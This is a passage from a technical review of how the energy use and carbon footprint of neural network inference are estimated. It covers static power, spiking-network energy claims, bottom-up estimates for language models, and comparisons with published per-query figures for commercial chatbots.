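The static term belongs only in a bottom-up estimate. An efficiency estimate already includes static power through the card's rating, but only the small share that each FLOP carries at peak speed. At lower utilisation the share grows:

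static energy per FLOP = static power ÷ (utilisation × peak FLOPS)

On an A100 with a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOPS, a constant draw of 80 W adds 0.26 pJ per operation at full utilisation and 26 pJ at 1%. The arithmetic itself takes 0.70 pJ per operation, based on the measured coefficients.

A utilisation of 1% is realistic. Enskat and Wiesner found utilisation of about 1% at batch size 1 and 28% to 44% at batch size 128. Power at batch size 1 was still about 60% of the power at batch size 128, so each useful FLOP took at least 13 times as much energy at the smaller batch size. These were training runs, and inference may differ.

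Tools such as nvidia-smi report "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which the GPU is running anything, which differs from the utilisation in the formula. This share was 40% to 55% at batch size 1 on the Nvidia cards, and 100% at every batch size on an AMD card. Using it in the formula would understate static energy by a factor of 30 or more.

Multiplying a card's rated power by its running time overestimates its energy use. *WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) used this method as a baseline for servers running language models. The baseline came closest to the measured power when the rating was multiplied by 0.6 for a busy server and 0.2 for a quiet one, so the unscaled rating would be roughly five times too high for the quiet server.

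### Who should pay for idle time?

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power of 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days. In jobs of at least two hours, the GPUs spent 15% of their time and 10% of their energy with a program loaded but almost no activity. For services that answer requests as they arrive, the energy share was 48% on the university's cluster, and between 7% and 65% when Lei and colleagues replayed request records from commercial services. In those replays, even a count that predicted the active energy perfectly would underestimate the total by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9.

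According to *Energy Calculus* (2026), two computations that run on a device at the same time share its static power, while two that run one after the other each draw it for their own duration. This rule covers only the time when programs are running, so an estimate still needs a way to allocate the energy the device uses between runs.

Suppose an A100 with a static power of 80 W receives ten images a second and spends 2 ms on each. Counting static energy only during those 2 ms gives 0.16 J per image. Dividing all of the GPU's static energy among the images gives 8 J per image. If the GPU would stay on anyway, one extra image adds no static energy.

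An estimate for a service that has a GPU to itself should include all of the GPU's idle energy, because the GPU stays on only so that the service can respond at once. Of the three methods, only this one gives shares that add up to the electricity the GPU used. If several services share the GPU, the estimate can divide the idle energy according to the capacity each reserves. Counting no idle energy, like using marginal carbon intensity, suits a decision such as whether to send one more image to a GPU that is already running. A phone is on for many other reasons, so an estimate for a photo app can reasonably count only the time its network keeps the processor awake.

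### Three workloads, three rankings

The next table applies the same changes to three uses of an A100. Each starting estimate uses the 7 nm coefficients with 32-bit numbers and HBM2.

- The busy GPU runs AlexNet's convolutional layers in batches of 64, at half its peak speed.
- The second runs only the fully connected layers, for one image at a time, as fast as its memory can deliver the weights.
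- The mostly idle GPU runs all of AlexNet on ten images a second, and the images pay for all its idle time.

Each entry is the factor by which one change alters the estimate. The estimate covers only counted energy in the first two columns and also includes static energy in the third.

| Change | Convolutional, busy | Fully connected, batch of 1 | Whole network, mostly idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data reuse | 355 | 4 | 1.1 |
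| 8-bit integers | 12 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 45 nm coefficients with DDR | 2.9 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Batch of 1 instead of 64, or the reverse | 1.3 | 39 | 1.0 |
| Rated peak efficiency instead of counts | 2.3 | 39 | 1.0 |
| Static power left out | 2.0 | 1.9 | 660 |

PUE and carbon intensity multiply the whole estimate, so their factors are the same for all three workloads.

For the busy convolutional network, assumptions about data reuse could change the estimate by far the most. But good accelerators come close to perfect reuse, so assuming the wrong number format is more likely to cause a large error. For the fully connected layers, the batch size and the peak rating matter most. On the mostly idle GPU, the counts hardly matter. Halving the number of MACs would barely change the estimate, while a drop from ten images a second to one would multiply the energy per image by ten.

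An estimate can be wrong even about whether changing the number format raises or lowers energy use. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, compared 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point versions of language models. The 8-bit versions used 13% to 56% more energy in batches of 8 to 16 requests, but up to 29% less in batches of 65 to 256. Converting numbers to the narrower format adds work, and small batches leave the faster 8-bit arithmetic units mostly unused.

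### How errors combine

Errors multiply when the quantities are multiplied, but an error in one term of a sum changes the total only in proportion to that term's share. In the 60 W example, doubling the counted 43 mJ raises the total by only 26%, from 163 to 206 mJ. The sum therefore needs its own error range before it is converted to grams.

With a PUE of 1.45 and the US average of 341 g per kilowatt-hour, 163 mJ per inference comes to 22 g of CO2 equivalent per million inferences. Suppose the energy could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the PUE by 1.25 and the carbon intensity by 1.3. If all three err in the same direction, the combined factor is 2 × 1.25 × 1.3 = 3.25, which gives a range of 7 to 73 g.

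If the errors are independent, they will often partly cancel. The usual method is to add the squares of their logarithms:

combined factor = exp √((ln 2)² + (ln 1.25)² + (ln 1.3)²) = 2.17

This gives a range of 10 to 49 g. The energy error alone would give a factor of 2, so the other two errors add little to the combined factor of 2.17. Knowing the PUE exactly would reduce that factor only to 2.10. Timing the network or finding out how busy the device is would therefore improve the estimate more than refining the PUE.

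Errors in these estimates are often correlated. For example, assuming too large a batch understates weight traffic and overstates utilisation, and both errors lower the estimate. The wider range is safer in such cases.

### Comparing two networks on one device

An error that multiplies two estimates by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. Errors in PUE and carbon intensity cancel this way, and so does the choice of FLOP convention if both counts use the same one. An error in a single term, such as memory energy, cancels only if that term makes up the same share of both estimates. The table below illustrates this with AlexNet's FC6 and CONV3 layers. The first row is the baseline, and each later row changes only the assumption listed.

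| Assumptions | FC6 energy ÷ CONV3 energy |
|---|---|
| 45 nm, 32-bit, DDR, batch of 1, perfect reuse | 18 |
| Any other PUE or carbon intensity | 18 |
| 7 nm with HBM2 | 16 |
| 7 nm with HBM2 and 8-bit integers | 28 |
| Batch of 64 | 0.73 |
| No data reuse | 0.25 |
| FLOPs ÷ FLOPS per watt | 0.25 |

Outdated coefficients change the estimated joules more than threefold but have little effect on the ratio between layers. Assuming the wrong batch size or amount of reuse reverses the layers' ranking. The last two rows agree because, without reuse, memory accesses are proportional to MACs, so a bottom-up estimate ranks layers exactly as a FLOP count does.

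Leaving out static power also distorts comparisons between networks. Adding the same idle energy to both estimates pulls their ratio towards 1, so a network with half the counted energy of another may use almost as much total energy in practice.

The ratio between two networks' energy use on one device may also not hold on another. Nguyen and Pan fitted a straight line to their measurements, in which energy on the older RTX 3080 equals 1.61 times energy on the RTX 5090, plus 52.8 J. By this line, two networks that use 10 and 100 J on the newer card would use 69 and 214 J on the older one. The order stays the same, but the tenfold difference shrinks to about threefold.

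### The dispute over spiking networks

Researchers on spiking neural networks disagree about how much energy these networks save, largely because many estimates leave out memory. A neuron in a spiking network sends either a spike (1) or nothing (0) at each of several time steps. Multiplying a weight by 1 changes nothing, so the chip only has to add the weight to a running total, and it can skip the addition when no spike arrives. Papers in the field usually take 0.9 pJ per addition and 4.6 pJ per MAC from Horowitz's 45 nm values, which gives

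estimated saving = 4.6 ÷ (0.9 × time steps × spike rate)

where the spike rate is the share of inputs that spike in one time step. With four time steps and a spike rate of 10%, the saving is nearly 13-fold.

*SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) surveyed 17 recent papers on large spiking networks. Thirteen used this method or a close variant, and none reported a measurement on neuromorphic hardware (chips built for spiking networks).

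Supporters have a point about the arithmetic, but a chip must also read a weight before adding it, store each neuron's running total between time steps and deliver every spike to its destination. *Neuromorphic LiDAR-based Bird's Eye View Object Detection using Energy-efficient Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) calls the 5.1-fold difference per operation "a direct consequence of eliminating the multiplier circuit". *SpikeAD* (2026) uses the same two values and states that they exclude memory access, data movement, routing and control.

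#### What remains after adding memory

In *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?*, Bhattacharjee, Yin and colleagues (2023) simulated six spiking methods with estimated energy savings of 10- to 83-fold on two chip designs. The savings fell to 1.3- to 6.8-fold on a digital design and 2- to 25-fold on an analogue one. On the digital design, when a neuron didn't spike, the chip skipped the addition but still fetched from memory. Each saving is relative to the baseline in the method's original paper, so the six are not all compared with the same ordinary network.

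Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, also object to the usual comparison with a 32-bit network. Over five time steps, a neuron can spike between zero and five times, so it can signal only six values. An ordinary network can represent the same values with three-bit activations, and each MAC then takes far less than the 4.6 pJ of a 32-bit MAC. A spiking network with five time steps uses less energy than this three-bit network only if its spike rate is below about 5.7%.

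Yan and colleagues then measured spike rates in trained networks and put them into their model. With three time steps, the spiking version of the image network VGG16 used 1% less energy than the ordinary version on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. It used 41% more with five time steps and 2.2 times as much with seven. Two other analyses had similar results. In *STEP* (2025), a spiking network used slightly less energy for arithmetic than a low-precision ordinary one, but more once memory was included. *Sustainable AI* (2025) finds that well-optimised ordinary networks use less energy unless the spiking network has few time steps and very rare spikes.

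Yan and colleagues' result depends heavily on one coefficient. They assume that sending a bit as a separate spike takes 3.0 pJ, a value from Intel's first Loihi research chip, while sending it in a continuous stream takes 0.25 pJ. With this twelvefold difference, the spiking version of VGG16 used less energy than the non-spiking version in one of 12 test cases. With a fourfold difference, it used less in 11 cases. With no difference, it used 13% to 41% less in all 12. A chip that routed spikes more efficiently could reverse the conclusion.

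Adding memory accesses can also bias a comparison in favour of spiking networks. LEAT-EDGE's `qualia_plugin_snn.postprocessing.EnergyEstimationMetric` module, based on a 2022 model by Lemaire and others, counts a weight read for every MAC of an ordinary convolution. For CONV3, it counts 149.5 million weight reads, although a chip with perfect reuse needs only 0.88 million from its more energy-intensive memory. An ordinary network on a chip with good reuse would use much less energy than the module estimates.

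Oh and Lee looked at absolute energy instead. They simulated three spiking transformers, large networks for recognising images, on systems of chips like Intel's newer Loihi 2. These are the results for one of them, called SDT V1:

| Included in the estimate | Energy per image (mJ) |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 4.5 |
| Additions counted as the chip performs them | 8.5 |
| Plus reading a weight for each addition | 185 |
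| Plus updating neurons and routing spikes | 249 |
| Plus static power | 353 |

The final energy figure for SDT V1 is 78 times the published one. The factors for the other two networks are 42 and 30, and all three are at least 10 even under the most favourable assumptions. In the simulation, SDT V1 also uses more energy than one of its rivals (353 against 317 mJ), although its published estimate is lower (4.5 against 7.5 mJ).

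This is strong evidence that the published joules are too low, but it doesn't show that spiking networks use more energy than ordinary ones. Oh and Lee don't compare the two, and the 4.6 pJ figure used for ordinary networks also leaves out memory. Their Loihi 2 coefficients are based on a single published workload. The coefficients agreed well with a second workload but gave a dynamic power 11 to 22 times too low for a third.

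#### The reply from defenders

Defenders answer that spiking networks need hardware designed for them. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) argues that measurements on ordinary processors hardly reflect the savings possible on neuromorphic chips. Better memory can also reduce the largest term in Oh and Lee's results. They assign about 23 pJ to each addition and its weight read, whereas *LOKI* (2025) reports 0.266 pJ per operation for a small 22 nm design, with a 5.4-fold gain from redesigned SRAM. The 0.266 pJ figure comes from a circuit simulation of one layer with every input active, so it is a peak efficiency and has the same weakness as a GPU's rating.

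Measurements on real chips are more persuasive than estimates. *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026) compares a spiking network on a Xylo chip with an ordinary network on a Jetson Orin Nano. The Xylo drew 0.52 mW for 315 ms, or 0.16 mJ per inference. The Jetson drew 5.7 W for 0.81 ms, or 4.6 mJ, which is 28 times as much. The Xylo was about 390 times slower, but that may not matter in an implant that must run continuously on very little power.

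*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) treats static power more carefully. It compares Loihi 2 with the same type of Jetson on removing noise from audio, where a new piece of sound arrives every 8 ms. Both devices finish processing each piece before the next arrives, so the paper counts static power over the full 8 ms and dynamic power only during computation. Loihi 2 still used at most a third as much energy as the Jetson. However, the Jetson ran in 32-bit precision, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations. According to the paper, a better optimised Jetson version could narrow the gap.

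Both experiments compare a specialised chip with a general-purpose module that has much higher static power, so they can't separate the benefit of spikes from the benefit of a small chip. An ordinary low-precision network on an equally small chip would be a fairer comparison. The measurements support using neuromorphic chips in small, always-on devices, but not the savings that papers calculate from 0.9 and 4.6 pJ alone.

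## Does the method carry over to language models?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its output one token at a time. Nearly all language models are transformers, and a transformer consists mostly of fully connected layers, so the formulas for those layers still apply. But a language model can have billions of weights, while AlexNet has 61 million. The number of times a chip must fetch those weights also depends on whether the model is processing input or generating output.

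### Operations per token

A transformer is a stack of blocks with the same structure. Each block represents a token as a list of d numbers, where d is the hidden size. The first half of the block, attention, lets a token use information from earlier tokens. Three fully connected layers turn the token's numbers into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens, uses the results to weight and sum their values, and passes the sum through a fourth fully connected layer. The second half, the feed-forward part, expands the list to 4d numbers and shrinks it back to d.

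*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) counts the operations step by step. In the original transformer design, each block has 4d² weights in its attention layers and 8d² in its feed-forward layers. Each weight takes part in one MAC, or two FLOPs, per token, so a block's 12d² weights need 24d² FLOPs per token.

Comparing queries with keys and summing the values adds 4d FLOPs per block for every earlier token, where d is the hidden size. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, 80 blocks and a hidden size of 8,192, so each earlier token adds 2.6 million FLOPs to the 140 billion for the weights. Attention adds 2% after 1,000 tokens and takes as many FLOPs as the weights only after about 53,000.

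### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill. With a 500-token prompt, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it in 500 MACs, as it can for a fully connected layer with a batch of 500.

During decoding, when the model writes its answer, each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip must fetch all the weights again for every token. A service can use one fetch for several tokens only by answering several users' requests at once.

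The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. This saves arithmetic but adds memory traffic, because every new token requires reading the whole cache. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026), a study of models running on users' own devices, counts only the weights and the cache when it approximates the memory traffic of decoding.

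### A model with 70 billion weights

At 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 GB. With the coefficients measured on the H100, one token at a batch size of one needs:

1. 70 billion × 16 bits × 11.68 pJ = 13.1 J to fetch the weights
2. 70 billion × 2 FLOPs × 0.52 pJ = 0.07 J for the arithmetic

An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 6,577 J, or 1.8 Wh, and memory accounts for over 99% of it. In a batch of 64, the requests share each weight fetch, so a token takes 0.28 J and the answer takes 0.04 Wh, 47 times less.

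The next table adds a 500-token prompt and the key-value cache, assuming that the chip also reads all 64 prompts together.

| Energy per request (J) | Batch of 1 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, arithmetic | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Prompt, weights | 13.1 | 0.2 |
| Answer, arithmetic | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Answer, weights | 6,540.8 | 102.2 |
| Answer, key-value cache | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Total | 6,638.2 | 186.7 |

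Processing the prompt, or prefill, takes less than 1% of the energy at a batch size of one but 20% at 64. Measurements show a similar contrast. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that prefill used almost none of the energy on a single A100. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues attribute 26% of the energy to prefill when heavily batched servers run Llama 3.1 8B with 512 input and 512 output tokens.

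These totals leave out static power, communication between GPUs, the rest of the server and cooling. The weights alone need two 80 GB H100s, which would take about 21 ms to read them. Each H100 draws 122 W when idle with a program loaded, so static power adds 5 J per token at a batch size of one. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher reference value of 26.1 pJ per bit for an H100 that draws its full rated power while reading memory at top speed. Using that value raises the energy for fetching the weights from 13 J to 29 J per token.

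### Long contexts

Llama 3 70B uses grouped-query attention, in which several queries share each key and value, so the keys and values are each 1,024 numbers wide instead of 8,192. One token's cache entries in all 80 blocks take up 2.6 million bits, and reading them takes 31 microjoules. After 1,000 tokens, reading the cache adds 0.03 J to each new token. After 100,000 tokens it adds 3.1 J, 11 times the 0.28 J that a token otherwise takes in a batch of 64. Batching doesn't reduce this energy because every request has its own cache. A 100,000-token cache also fills 33 GB, so far fewer long requests fit in memory together.

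The width of the key-value cache can affect energy use more than the number of weights. In the measurements that Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues use, Qwen2 1.5B produced 49 tokens per joule, while the slightly smaller OPT 1.3B produced only 21. OPT stores a separate key and value for every query head, while Qwen2 shares each key and value among six query heads.

Coding assistants make long contexts common, since they send the conversation so far with every request. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* analyses ten weeks of one engineer's work with such an assistant. Of nearly a billion tokens, 95% were earlier context read from a cache. A typical request had 153,000 cached tokens and produced 389 new ones. The paper estimates that the work used 248 kWh, about 90% of it for reading the cache. But nobody has checked the formula against a meter for contexts of this length, and assuming the full width for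 keys and values would multiply this estimate by 6.7.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with several alternatives, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The arithmetic per token is then two FLOPs for each active weight, meaning each weight the token uses.

In a mixture-of-experts model, memory traffic is proportional to the active weights per token only at a batch size of one. Suppose a block has eight experts and each token uses two, so a single token requires fetching 25% of the experts. In a batch of 16, different tokens choose different experts, and if the choices are random, the chip must fetch on average 1 − 0.75¹⁶ = 99% of them. Batching therefore reduces expert fetches per token only fourfold, compared with sixteenfold for a dense model. An estimate that multiplies the active weights by the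 energy per bit and divides by the batch size would underestimate the energy of fetching experts by a factor of four.

### Checking *From Tokens to Watt-hours*

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis and colleagues, July 2026) is the published estimator closest to this calculation. It uses the same two H100 coefficients, counts FLOPs and memory traffic separately, and includes the key-value cache. Vartziotis and colleagues compare their estimates with the energy Caravaca and colleagues measured for requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens. The last column of the table below shows the errors after one correction, which is explained after the table.

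| Weights (billions) | Measured (Wh) | Estimate (Wh) | Error | Error with 2 FLOPs per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0093 | 0.0118 | +27% | −23% |
| 24 | 0.0263 | 0.0324 | +23% | −29% |
| 70 | 0.1792 | 0.1707 | −5% | −27% |
| 72 | 0.2333 | 0.1707 | −27% | −44% |

Errors of 5% to 27% would be excellent for predictions, but here they are weak evidence of accuracy because the estimator was fitted to the same study by Caravaca and colleagues. It multiplies its memory traffic by factors that grow with model size, and Vartziotis and colleagues set the six numbers in those factors by fitting them to only four models.

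The estimator also assumes six FLOPs per weight per token. That is the usual figure for training, which includes the backward pass, but inference needs only two. If two is used and nothing else changes, all four estimates are too low, by 23% to 44%. Refitting the memory factors could restore the agreement, so the comparison can't show how the energy divides between arithmetic and memory.

The estimator's memory term has a larger problem. For the 70-billion-weight model, it counts the equivalent of fetching 24% of the weights once for the entire request, or about 9 J. The weights don't fit in the chip's 50 MB cache, so a real GPU must fetch them for every token. The simple count above gives 6,541 J for these fetches at a batch size of one and 102 J at a batch size of 64. The later paper, *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, acknowledges that the memory term doesn't reconstruct the actual transfers, but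 keeps both that term and the six FLOPs.

The paper's printed formulas also don't reproduce its estimate for this model. With the paper's constants, they give 0.43 Wh, 2.5 times the 0.17 Wh in the table.

The general approach carries over to language models. The two hardware coefficients come from separate measurements and don't depend on the fit. Dividing a request into prefill and decoding, and memory traffic into weights and cache, is also sound. The order of magnitude is reasonable too, since the measured 0.18 Wh for the 70-billion-weight model lies between the simple count's 0.05 Wh at a batch size of 64 and 1.8 Wh at a batch size of one. If nothing outside the count used energy, the count would match the measurement at a batch size of about 12. However, the published accuracy doesn't show how well the method would do on a new model.

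### An outside test

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues measured 13 dense models with 1 to 9 billion weights, each running on one H100 with 49 combinations of prompt and answer length. They fitted several formulas to the data, with one set of coefficients for all the models.

| Formula | Fitted coefficients | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, refitted | 6 | 38% |
| Total FLOPs and total memory accesses | 3 | 39% |
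| SIMPLE | 4 | 12% |

Even with coefficients fitted to the same GPU, estimates from FLOP and memory-access counts were off by nearly 40%. The fitted values may explain the error. The second formula assigns 4.3 pJ to each memory access. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues consider this consistent with measured values, but each access in their count fetches a 16-bit number, which takes 187 pJ from HBM, 43 times as much. They also count all the weight fetches separately for every request, although the server could process up to 1,024 requests together. The fit probably compensated for this overcounting by lowering the energy assigned to every access, including reads of the key-value cache, which requests can't share.

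SIMPLE, their own formula, avoids this by pricing the parts of a request separately:

E = a × d²L × T_in + b × dLR × (T_in × T_out + T_out² ÷ 2) + (c + e × dL) × T_out

T_in and T_out are the numbers of prompt and answer tokens, L is the number of blocks, and R is the number of keys per query (1 for OPT and 1/6 for Qwen2 1.5B). The first term covers the prompt, the second covers reading the cache, and the third covers the remaining work for each new token. When the researchers left each model out of the fit in turn and predicted its energy, the average error was 13%. The coefficients a, b, c and e hold only for this GPU, software and batching, so a designer would need new measurements for another server.

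A formula fitted to a single model can be much more accurate than one fitted to many. *SweetSpot* (2026) presents a formula that counts memory accesses as well as FLOPs. When Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted it to each of 13 models separately, its average error was below 2%, but with one set of coefficients for all 13, the error was 63%.

The data also provide a check on the unfitted H100 coefficient. For OPT 1.3B with 512 input tokens and 512 output tokens, SIMPLE attributes 40 mJ per new token to the key-value cache. Multiplying the number of bits in the cache by the coefficient, 11.68 pJ per bit, gives 14 mJ, about a third as much. The bottom-up estimates for the Jetson Orin were too low by a similar factor, and static power probably explains part of the gap here too.

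### When FLOPs predict energy

A FLOP count can track energy use very well in large transformers that generate images. These are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it in each of 10 to 50 passes through the network. In *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2026) measured four diffusion models, mostly on an A100 and always with a batch size of one. For the three that were transformers, energy rose almost in proportion to FLOPs, with fitted exponents of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 would mean exact proportionality. The constant of proportionality still had to be measured. One model, Flux, used more than seven times as much energy in 32-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic for the same FLOP count.

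Memory traffic explains the contrast with language models. A diffusion model processes the whole image in every pass. Qwen-Image, one of the four, divides the image into patches of 16×16 pixels, so a 1,024×1,024 image has 4,096 patches. The chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. The table compares the energy of the arithmetic done with a weight to the energy of fetching it, using the A100 coefficients and 16-bit numbers.

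| Workload | MACs per weight fetched | Arithmetic energy ÷ fetch energy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writing, batch of 1 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Language model writing, batch of 64 | 64 | 0.4 |
| 256×256 image | 256 | 1.7 |
| Language model reading a 500-token prompt | 500 | 3.3 |
| 1,024×1,024 image | 4,096 | 27 |

The weight fetches make up over a third of the estimated total for the small image, but ignoring them hardly changes the estimate for the large one. Iyengar and colleagues tested their formula on Qwen-Image, which they had not used to fit it, and found the worst fit at 256×256 pixels. They also suspect that memory access is the cause.

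FLOP counts can also mispredict energy use for reasons other than batch size. The language models in *Beyond FLOPs* are only about 3 MB and classify a piece of code in one pass, without generating text. When detecting duplicated code, one model needed 0.20 billion FLOPs and used 8,001 J over the test runs, while another needed 2.4 billion and used 4,423 J. Even in the vulnerability task, where FLOPs and energy generally rose together, a model with 1.16 billion FLOPs used 41,122 J and one with 5.27 billion used 11,945 J.

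For duplicated code, energy use was most strongly associated with the number of attention heads, the separate sets of queries and keys into which attention divides its work. This fits the operation counts of Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues. Splitting the same hidden size into more heads leaves the FLOPs unchanged, but each head produces its own table of comparisons between tokens. Unless the software keeps these tables on the chip, doubling the number of heads doubles the memory traffic for them.

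WattGPU, which predicts the power and speed of language models from public specifications, gives more direct evidence for the role of memory. Fadel Argerich and colleagues tested it on 42 dense models and eight types of GPU. As a baseline, they estimated the time per token without counting FLOPs, by dividing the size of the weights by the GPU's memory bandwidth. For servers answering requests as they arrived, this baseline ranked GPUs and models well, with rank correlations of about 0.9, but its median error was 30%. For large batches processed at full speed, the error was 80%.

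WattGPU's trained model reduced the server error to 8.5% for types of GPU that were not in its training data. The time needed to read all the weights once was its most informative input, well ahead of the GPU's FLOPS. But for servers the model predicts average power and time per token separately, and multiplying the two doesn't give energy per token because the average power includes idle periods.

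Because of those idle periods, a GPU with a lower rated efficiency can draw less power. The H100 in the study is rated at 2.09 trillion FLOPS per watt and the older, smaller A30 at 1.00, so an estimate based on these ratings would give the A30 about twice the energy use for the same model. But on a lightly loaded server running Llama 3.1 8B, the A30 drew 43% less power than the H100 and still produced each token within the researchers' 25 ms limit.

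## How do these estimates compare with published figures for AI's environmental cost?

The estimates for a 70-billion-weight language model were 0.05 Wh per request in a batch of 64 and 1.8 Wh for a request processed alone. Most published figures for a short chatbot answer lie between the two. Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query in a blog post quoted by Willison (2025). Epoch AI estimates about 0.3 Wh in *How much energy does ChatGPT use*. At Microsoft, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*) estimate a median of 0.31 Wh for large models.

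| Source | Wh per request | Method | System boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 (median) | Power readings from Google's servers | Accelerators, host computers, idle machines, cooling and power distribution |
| Altman | 0.34 ("average") | Not stated | Not stated |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 (typical) | FLOPs, with assumed utilisation and power | Servers, cooling and power distribution |
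| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 (median) | Measured speed of open models, with assumed power | Servers, cooling and power distribution |

Altman's figure is the hardest to use because, as Mytton points out in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, an average query could mean one exchange or a whole conversation.

### What Google's figure includes

Google measured electricity use at the power supplies of the servers that run Gemini, including spare machines kept ready for peaks in demand. It then used power usage effectiveness (PUE) to add the energy for cooling and power distribution, and divided the total by the number of prompts. The table shows how much each part adds to the figure.

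| Included | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| Accelerators (GPUs and TPUs) | 0.14 |
| Plus the host computers' processors and memory | 0.20 |
| Plus idle machines | 0.22 |
| Plus cooling and power distribution | 0.24 |

An estimate that covers only the accelerators must therefore be multiplied by about 1.7 to match the full figure. Elsworth and colleagues also give a narrower value of 0.10 Wh, which resembles a typical benchmark. It counts only the accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. Even the full figure leaves out training, the user's device and the internet connection.

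Google's median is the average energy per prompt of a single model, rather than the middle value of all prompts. The company ranks its models by average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. If one model served most prompts, its average would be the reported median. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh per prompt in May 2024. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Because the figure can jump when a different model takes the middle position, some of the fall may come from a smaller model replacing a larger one there.

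### Why the carbon figure is so low

Google reports 0.03 g of CO2 equivalent per prompt. Electricity accounts for 0.023 g and hardware for most of the other 0.010 g. Dividing 0.023 g by the prompt's 0.24 Wh gives about 94 g per kilowatt-hour, far below the US average of 341 g, because Google uses market-based accounting, which credits its contracts for clean electricity. In 2024 the grids that supply its data centres averaged 345 g per kilowatt-hour, and those contracts reduced the figure by 251 g.

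The next table applies other intensities to the same 0.24 Wh. The last row uses the CLEER dashboard's default.

| Carbon intensity (g per kWh) | Electricity (g per prompt) | With hardware (g per prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| 94, Google market-based | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| 345, Google location-based | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| 640, on-site gas | 0.154 | 0.164 |

With location-based accounting, a prompt emits nearly three times as much as Google reports. Mistral's life-cycle assessment of its own model gives a much higher figure of 1.14 g for a 400-token answer. Mistral doesn't disclose the energy per answer, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from electricity.

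### Epoch AI's estimate from FLOPs

Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4o, the main ChatGPT model in early 2025, uses 100 billion weights per token and runs on H100s:

1. 500 tokens × 2 FLOPs × 100 billion weights = 100 trillion FLOPs
2. 100 trillion ÷ the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOPS = 0.1 seconds
3. 0.1 seconds ÷ 10% utilisation = 1 second
4. 1 second × 1,500 W × 70% = 1,050 J, or 0.3 Wh

The 1,500 W includes each GPU's share of the power used by the server and the building, and the 70% accounts for GPUs rarely drawing their maximum power. The H100's rated efficiency alone gives 71 J, or 0.02 Wh. Correcting for power and utilisation raises the estimate 15-fold, mostly because of the assumed utilisation.

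Epoch AI checked the 10% utilisation figure against market prices. At full speed, generating a million tokens with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, would cost about 22 cents in rented H100 time. Providers charged $3.50 on average. If they made no profit and GPU rental was their only cost, their GPUs ran at about 6% of peak. Any profit or other cost would mean higher utilisation, so 10% is plausible but far from certain.

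Alex de Vries's widely quoted 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh assumed 2,000 output tokens instead of 500, and older GPUs running at maximum power. The longer output alone would account for a factor of four.

Oviedo and colleagues start from the measured speed of open models, so they don't have to guess the utilisation. For example, a server with eight H100s that draws 7.1 kW and produces 2,500 tokens a second would use 2.9 J per token. A 300-token answer would then take 0.24 Wh, or 0.29 Wh with a PUE of 1.2. They ran 10,000 such calculations with random answer lengths, power levels and PUEs. Half of the results for models with more than 200 billion weights fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They call the method bottom-up, although it counts tokens rather than operations and memory accesses.

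### Measurements of open models

Anyone with suitable hardware can measure the energy use of a model whose weights are public. Oviedo and colleagues list two measurements for Llama 3.1 70B in 16-bit precision, one from AI Energy Score and one from version 3.0 of the ML.ENERGY benchmark. Both include only the energy used by the GPUs. The table compares them with the count-based estimates for a model of the same size.

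| Conditions | Measured (Wh) | Counted (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 1.72 | 1.84 |
| Many requests together (count: batch of 64) | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The two measurements differ 43-fold and the two counts 36-fold, so sharing weight fetches between requests can explain nearly all of the gap between the measurements. The close match in absolute values is partly luck, because the counts omit static power and assume 500-token answers, while answers in the ML.ENERGY test averaged 361 tokens.

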